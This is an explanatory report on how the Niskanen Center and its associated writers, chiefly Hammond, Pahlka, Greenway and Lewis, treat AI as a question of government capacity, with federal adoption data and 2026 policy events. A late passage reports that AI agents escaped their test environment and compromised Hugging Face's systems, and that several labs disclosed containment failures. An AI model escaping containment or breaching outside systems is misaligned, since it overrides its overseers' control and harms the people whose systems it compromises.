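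The same goes for soft law, which Hagemann and his co-authors had expected to spread partly because Congress was working badly. Lindsey described much the same problem but wanted to repair the institutions instead of working around them. His point about public participation also applies to the multistakeholder meetings that Hagemann had come to rely on for legitimacy, where large companies can afford to send people to every session.

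Rebuilding Congress would have weakened one of the Center's advantages. Lindsey complained that lawmakers without enough staff had to rely on lobbyists for analysis and draft bills. In its 2019 prospectus, the Center had given the same shortage as one reason politicians listen to think tanks, which can offer overworked staff a "legislative subsidy" of free research.

Under the third item on Lindsey's list, the new agenda included technology that government buys and uses, which was a separate matter from whether to regulate private companies' technology.

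Taylor left the presidency in 2021, and Ted Gayer, an economist and executive vice president at the Brookings Institution, took over in August 2022. *Niskanen Center announces leadership transition* (Tavlas, 2026) reported that Gayer was stepping down after nearly four years. Gayer's arrival can't explain the turn to state capacity, since Lindsey's paper came out nine months before he took over and the argument for effective government dates from Taylor's presidency.

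### Hammond's writing on AI

Samuel Hammond, another co-author of the December 2018 paper, was the Center's director of social policy. He connected AI with government capacity, but mostly outside the Center. His Niskanen Center author page, *Samuel Hammond*, lists 20 items from August 2021 to September 2022 on subjects such as the child tax credit, marriage penalties and medical debt, and none has AI in its title.

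Samuel Hammond wrote about AI on his personal newsletter, Second Best. In December 2022 he published *Before the flood* (Hammond, 2022), an essay on AI's future that starts from the impression Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* made on him as a child. He was apparently still on the Center's staff, since an episode of the podcast From the New World, *Samuel Hammond*, linked to the essay and introduced him as the Center's director of social policy.

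He then became senior economist at the Lincoln Network, a think tank later renamed the Foundation for American Innovation. The Lincoln Network announced that he would study state capacity and how technologies such as AI affect American institutions (*Lincoln welcomes Samuel Hammond as senior economist*). The announcement is undated, but he had moved by October 2023, when the podcast Macro Musings (2023) gave his new job and described him as a non-resident fellow at Niskanen. By August 2026 he was the foundation's director of AI policy and chief economist, and still a senior fellow at Niskanen, according to his foundation biography, *Samuel Hammond* (2026).

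His fullest statement from this period is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from his newsletter that the Foundation for American Innovation also published. He began by imagining that everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses for seeing through walls and clothing. Someone might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time for treatment, but privacy and security would collapse. The glasses work as their makers intended, so the example raises a different problem from MIRI's worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

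In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, Hammond wrote that people working on AI safety worried about what AI would do directly, whether by taking jobs or escaping human control, and overlooked how it would change institutions. In the third part, he explained that change through transaction costs, meaning the effort people spend on bargaining and coordinating. These costs partly shape institutions, so a technology that changes the costs can undermine institutions that used to work. As a precedent, he cited the printing press, which he said set off civil wars and eventually strengthened the nation-state.

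Hammond's "null hypothesis" was that widely available AI would be at least as destabilizing as printing. This put the burden of proof on those who doubted it, whereas Hagemann had put it on the people who feared AI. Printing is only one precedent, which is enough to establish that an information technology can be that disruptive, but not how likely AI is to be. Europe's religious wars also had causes other than printing.

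In December 2023 Hammond took the argument to the House Oversight Committee, testifying that cars had reshaped American institutions and where people lived, so it was a fallacy to think of them as only replacing the horse-drawn carriage (Hammond 2023). He expected AI to bring similar changes, and thought adopting it too slowly was riskier for government than adopting it at all. This is plausible for government as a whole, but it may not hold in every case, because an agency that uses a faulty system to decide who gets benefits can quickly hurt many people.

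Hammond later extended the argument to AGI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper borrowed the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that liberty survives only while the state and society keep each other in check. The paper argued that AGI could make the state powerful enough to watch and control everyone, or could strengthen private groups until the state lost its authority. It recommended technical safeguards, human oversight of automated decisions, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes. It also cited a trial in which a government used AI to detect fraud. The model identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

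## AI as a question of government capacity, 2024 to 2026

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka argued that American government gains little from AI when agencies lack the processes to make use of it. For example, a better fraud detector does little for a tax department that has no way to act on its warnings. Pahlka is a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center and wrote *Recoding America*, a book about government technology. Her essay first appeared that September in *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy, and the Center republished it among its state capacity studies. It covers only the government's own use of AI, not the regulation of private companies.

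Pahlka argued that rules get stricter as they move down a bureaucracy, which she called the "cascade of rigidity". Congress or the president sets out a general principle. A department turns it into guidance, and each agency, bureau and division below writes its own version, a little more specific and prescriptive than the last. The people doing the work end up without most of the discretion that Congress or the president meant to give them.

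### How a menu of options becomes a checklist

Her fullest example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). The law offers about 300 security measures, called controls, and lets the team building software choose the ones that suit that software. A competent team would pick the relevant controls and spend the rest of its time testing them.

But the team can't launch anything, even a simple website, until several layers of officials have signed off, and any one of them can stop it. Most of these officials don't know which controls matter, so they would have to trust the judgment of people they may never have met. Compliance officers have a strong reason to refuse. If the team skips controls 210 to 244 because it thinks they're irrelevant, and hackers later break in, it will look as if the agency cut corners. Nobody gets into similar trouble for demanding too many controls.

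The team therefore implements all 300, which adds months or even years and takes time away from testing. The software arrives late and is less secure, even though Pahlka considers the law fine as written. She gives no figures for how often this happens and relies on what government technologists report. But her explanation is plausible because it assumes only that each official is avoiding blame. Clearer wording in the law would not change who gets blamed.

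Hiring works much the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A human resources officer rejected him because the programming tools on his résumé didn't resemble the wording of the job description. The department advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

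### What Pahlka expected to happen with AI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Its safeguards for government systems included public consultation, studies of how a system affected different groups, a way to appeal its decisions and a right to opt out. Pahlka thought each safeguard was reasonable but expected them to become obstacles. Consulting the public through the usual rulemaking process takes four years on average, and she thought an AI system would be out of date after four months. The studies of effects on different groups could also stall. Researchers reviewed 25 agencies' plans under an earlier order and found that 21 agencies had serious trouble getting the data, largely because of laws on privacy and paperwork.

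She also worried about how the new rules would affect AI that already worked. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Read literally, the rules seemed to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes, and suspending the system until it met every requirement would cripple the mail.

In one earlier overreaction, an official in charge of a health data program told researchers that certain programs supplying its data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics. Someone eventually corrected the mistake. Such confusion affects oversight of AI as well as its use, because an official who can't distinguish AI from ordinary calculation is unlikely to notice which AI systems are dangerous.

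Pahlka wanted to keep some constraints but put much more effort into building skills. She compared the existing approach to perfecting the safety features of cars while neglecting driver education. She thought most agencies needed people who could use existing models rather than build new ones, and above all people who understood the agency's own work. When she helped California's unemployment agency in 2020, none of its 5,000 employees understood how all its computer systems fit together, and it had spent 11 years trying to buy a replacement.

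Pahlka also wanted Congress to ask agencies what was holding them back. When congressional staff asked her how to force one agency to perform better, she pointed out that decades of orders hadn't worked. The agency turned out to have almost no flexibility in how it spent its money, and the staff agreed to consider a fund the agency could use as needs arose. Pahlka acknowledged that this was a modest remedy for the problem she had described.

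### The State Capacity Initiative's agenda

In December 2024, Pahlka and Andrew Greenway, who had worked on digital government in Britain, turned this diagnosis into a program for the incoming administration and Congress in *The How We Need Now*. On its page for an online event of the same name, the Niskanen Center presented the paper as the work of its State Capacity Initiative, so it is closer to an institutional position than Pahlka's essay.

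The Initiative grew to five full-time staff in 2025, according to the Niskanen Center's *2025 Annual Report*. It also draws on senior fellows and commissioned researchers. Its work follows the four areas of the agenda.

| Area | Main proposals | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Civil service | Give managers more say in hiring; make it easier to dismiss poor performers | Screening large numbers of job applications |
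| Procedure | Remove rules that cost more than they protect; limit lawsuits over minor procedural faults | Finding obsolete or conflicting rules |
| Digital infrastructure | Fund software continuously; share common components between agencies | Looser rules on AI, with more skilled staff to use it |
| Feedback from results | Test policies on a small scale and adjust them | No proposed use; AI regulation as an example of policy falling behind |

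Pahlka and Greenway reported that 90 percent of federal hiring actions relied on applicants' ratings of their own skills and a résumé review by human resources staff, who often just looked for the exact words of the job description. Only 51 percent of these postings led to a job offer. They thought AI could help if human resources teams took responsibility for making good hires, not just for following the process. That condition matters because software that matched keywords would have rejected Jack Cable even faster than staff did. Their brief passage on screening doesn't address discrimination, a serious omission because the civil service rules they want to loosen exist partly to prevent bias.

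Pahlka and Greenway were more confident about using AI to clean up rules. The Pentagon's main procurement framework had grown from seven pages to more than 2,000, and officials in Ohio had used AI to find 2 million words they could readily cut from the state's code. Pahlka and Greenway called this a fairly neutral place to start, though they accepted that a language model could not settle disagreements over policy. The number of words cut is a poor measure of success, however, because deleting a long rule that nobody follows saves almost nothing, and a single short sentence can hold up a project for years.

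Pahlka and Greenway based their proposals for digital infrastructure on the idea that software is never finished. Agencies usually buy a system as one large project, cut the staff once it launches, and pay for another large project when it becomes outdated. Pahlka and Greenway wanted a small permanent team to start with the riskiest parts and keep improving the system. They gave the rules on AI only three paragraphs. They repeated Pahlka's warning about Biden's order there and asked for "greater internal competency and capacity, not more rules".

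The case for feedback draws on Universal Credit, which merged six British welfare benefits into one. After three years and £425 million, the program had not delivered a working service to any claimant. A new team, which began with 15 people, restarted it with 100 claimants in one part of south London. Within weeks they found problems in the policy itself, including its definition of a couple. When they showed the responsible minister a video of a couple struggling with the rules, he changed the policy immediately, which was easy because so few people were using the system. Universal Credit now serves more than five million households.

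Pahlka and Greenway mentioned AI regulation as an area that needed this kind of learning, because the technology was changing faster than lawmakers could consider proposals. They didn't say how to apply the method. It suits policies whose early mistakes are small and reversible, and mistakes in regulating the most capable AI systems may not be.

### Lewis on "faster inefficiency"

In *AI in government* (January 2026), Ann Lewis, a regular contributor to the Initiative, warned that agencies that adopted AI without changing how they worked would get "faster inefficiency". Her example was the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employees' retirement. The office could use AI to extract data from scanned files, but staff would still have to retrieve paper records from underground storage in Boyers, Pennsylvania. If, for example, retrieval and handling took 18 days and data entry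 took two, software that did the data entry instantly would shorten the process by only a tenth.

The example shows that a bottleneck limits the benefit of AI, which is a weaker claim than Lewis's claim that AI makes the process worse. AI could do so by sending work to the next office faster than people there could handle it, or by repeating an error across thousands of cases, but the retirement files are not an example of either.

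Lewis was also concerned about contractors. Agencies outsource most of their technology work and often let vendors define the problem, so they may pay for an old system labeled as AI. Budget rules often prevent agencies from keeping what they save, which gives them little reason to economize. She compared this to the move to cloud computing, when many agencies came to depend on a single supplier. Pahlka and Greenway had cited an estimate that the government might be overpaying for cloud services by $500 million a year, partly because it could usually commit to only one year at a time.

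She recommended that agencies define a problem before choosing a tool, set limits on what an AI system may do, and keep people responsible for legal and ethical decisions. She advised starting with pilots in lower-risk work, such as cleaning data or summarizing documents. She was also hopeful about AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence and could, for example, help disaster survivors apply to several agencies by reusing their information and flagging missing documents. She said this wouldn't require the agencies to modernize all their systems immediately, so AI can sometimes help people deal with a badly organized government before it is reformed.

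Lewis also responded to the view that AGI will make institutional reform unnecessary. She argued that the government has hundreds of thousands of data sources, systems and legal authorities, and that the difficulty lies in who owns them and is accountable for them. Her argument is convincing on legal authority, since even a highly intelligent system would need permission to read someone's tax records. It is weaker on the technical work of connecting systems, which more capable AI could plausibly do.

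### The evidence from federal agencies

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on agencies' lists of their AI uses, job advertisements and interviews with federal technologists. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023. Of the projects for which agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 percent were pilots or not yet in use. Brookings identified obstacles that would be familiar to Pahlka and Lewis: too few technical staff, fear of taking risks, slow procurement, and budgets that agencies must plan long before they know what AI will be able to do.

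Some evidence supports Lewis's worry about contractors. Projects not yet in use were split about evenly between in-house teams and contractors, but contractors had worked on 72 percent of those in full use. Agencies may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to expand them. As Brookings noted, newer projects may also rely more on in-house staff.

Lewis's main claim is harder to test because the lists don't record whether a service became faster or cheaper. The share of projects still in pilot could mean that projects are getting stuck or that many are new, and Brookings favored the second explanation. Facial recognition has helped shorten waits at airport security, so AI can bring gains when it takes over a task that contributes to delay.

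The evidence gives less support to Pahlka's prediction that safeguards would stop agencies from using AI. Reported uses roughly tripled, from 710 in 2023 to about 2,100 in 2024, while Biden's order was in force. Agencies classified only 16.5 percent of the 2024 uses as affecting people's rights or safety, so officials were not treating every system as dangerous. These figures are an incomplete test of the prediction because some of the increase came from clearer reporting instructions, and because President Trump revoked the order soon after taking office in January 2025, before its rules had much time to become rigid.

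She had also expected officials to err on the side of caution. But in 2025, more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information about how agencies were reducing their risks. A high-impact system is one whose output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Some agencies may have taken precautions without recording them. Still, incomplete paperwork had not stopped agencies from using the systems, which suggests that rules can become looser as well as stricter as they pass down through a bureaucracy.

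### Risks that move faster than reform

Pahlka and Greenway planned for a decade of reform and expected it to take more than one administration. If AI systems become outdated in months, as Pahlka wrote, a government that concentrates on improving itself may not be ready for dangers that appear in the meantime.

Events in 2026 strengthened this objection. Lewis had written in January that both the existential fears and the grandest hopes concerned "risks and capabilities that are not yet present in available systems". By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to an event notice from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026). In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents did not threaten human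 survival, but they went well beyond the procurement and data problems that Lewis emphasized. Her advice on permissions, monitoring and escalation applies to them, though she offered it for agencies' own systems.

The government had to improvise in June, when the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of some of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, as Americans for Responsible Innovation describes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. LawAI criticized the Commerce Department's export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, because officials had apparently been unprepared and used powers that Congress never designed for such systems. It wanted legislation as soon as possible.

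Pahlka could fairly reply that this is an example of low state capacity. A government with more experts and clearer powers would have had less need to improvise, and any new law would pass through the same bureaucracy that turned FISMA into a checklist. But that is a reason to build expertise on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) without waiting for the rest of the civil service to improve. Pahlka and Greenway's own examples show that government can move quickly when it has to. Officials built the website for ordering free COVID-19 tests in less than a month, but Pahlka and Greenway's agenda contains no comparable plan for frontier AI.

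### AI elsewhere in the Center

The Center's climate staff treat AI as a source of electricity demand. The Center wrote in its annual report that data centers serving the AI industry accounted for much of the rising demand straining the grid. The Salata Institute at Harvard cited an estimate that data centers' share of US power use could rise from about 4.5 percent to between 9 and 17 percent by 2030. Utilities often have to prepare for this demand before they know how much of it will appear.

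The Center's proposals include more high-voltage direct current transmission, which it promoted in a July 2025 report and a congressional briefing that September. New lines would help supply any large source of demand, so the case for them doesn't depend on forecasts about AI.

*Making AI policy*, an August 2025 episode of the Center's podcast *The Science of Politics*, covered AI regulation. The host, Matt Grossmann, is the political scientist whose research the founders had used to justify their approach to lobbying. He interviewed two academics about their studies. The academics' conclusions are not positions of the Center.

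Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado and his co-authors read 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and classified a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public or equality of opportunity. States under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and Democrats were more interested in consumer protection. The parties showed no clear difference on other AI bills, which mostly aimed at economic development. States were less likely to pass AI laws when inflation or unemployment rose, perhaps because lawmakers feared blame for lost jobs. Parinandi warned that the study was already dated because its data stop around the release of ChatGPT.

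The other guest, Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan, had studied AI bills in Congress and found that Democrats were more active and more positive about promoting the technology. When Grossmann asked why legislators treated AI as a fairly normal policy problem despite talk of extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi cited the influence of large companies that saw AI as a chance for profit.

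### The Center's position in 2026

The Center has no separate AI program. Its 2025 annual report mentions AI by name only in the climate chapter, and the projects it announced for the State Capacity Initiative concern the civil service, administrative procedure, veterans' services and the immigration agency. Pahlka and Lewis, rather than the Initiative's full-time staff, have produced the Center's main writing on AI.

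R.J. Lyman, the chair of the Center's board, became acting president on March 1, 2026, succeeding Ted Gayer. Tavlas reported that Gayer stayed on as a senior advisor through May and planned to continue as a senior fellow. Lyman used the title of president in the annual report, where he wrote that the Center should watch for "near-existential threats and generational opportunities" but did not say whether AI was one of them.

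The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes the choice Congress faced by November 2026 between two bipartisan coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans wanted to curb large technology companies and slow AI development, while pragmatists in both parties wanted to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Pahlka's and Lewis's work on helping agencies use AI is closer to the pragmatists' aims, but it doesn't address how to regulate the companies that build frontier models. The Niskanen Center appears to have published nothing on frontier AI legislation since June 2026 and has no evident position on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a comprehensive safety bill introduced that year.
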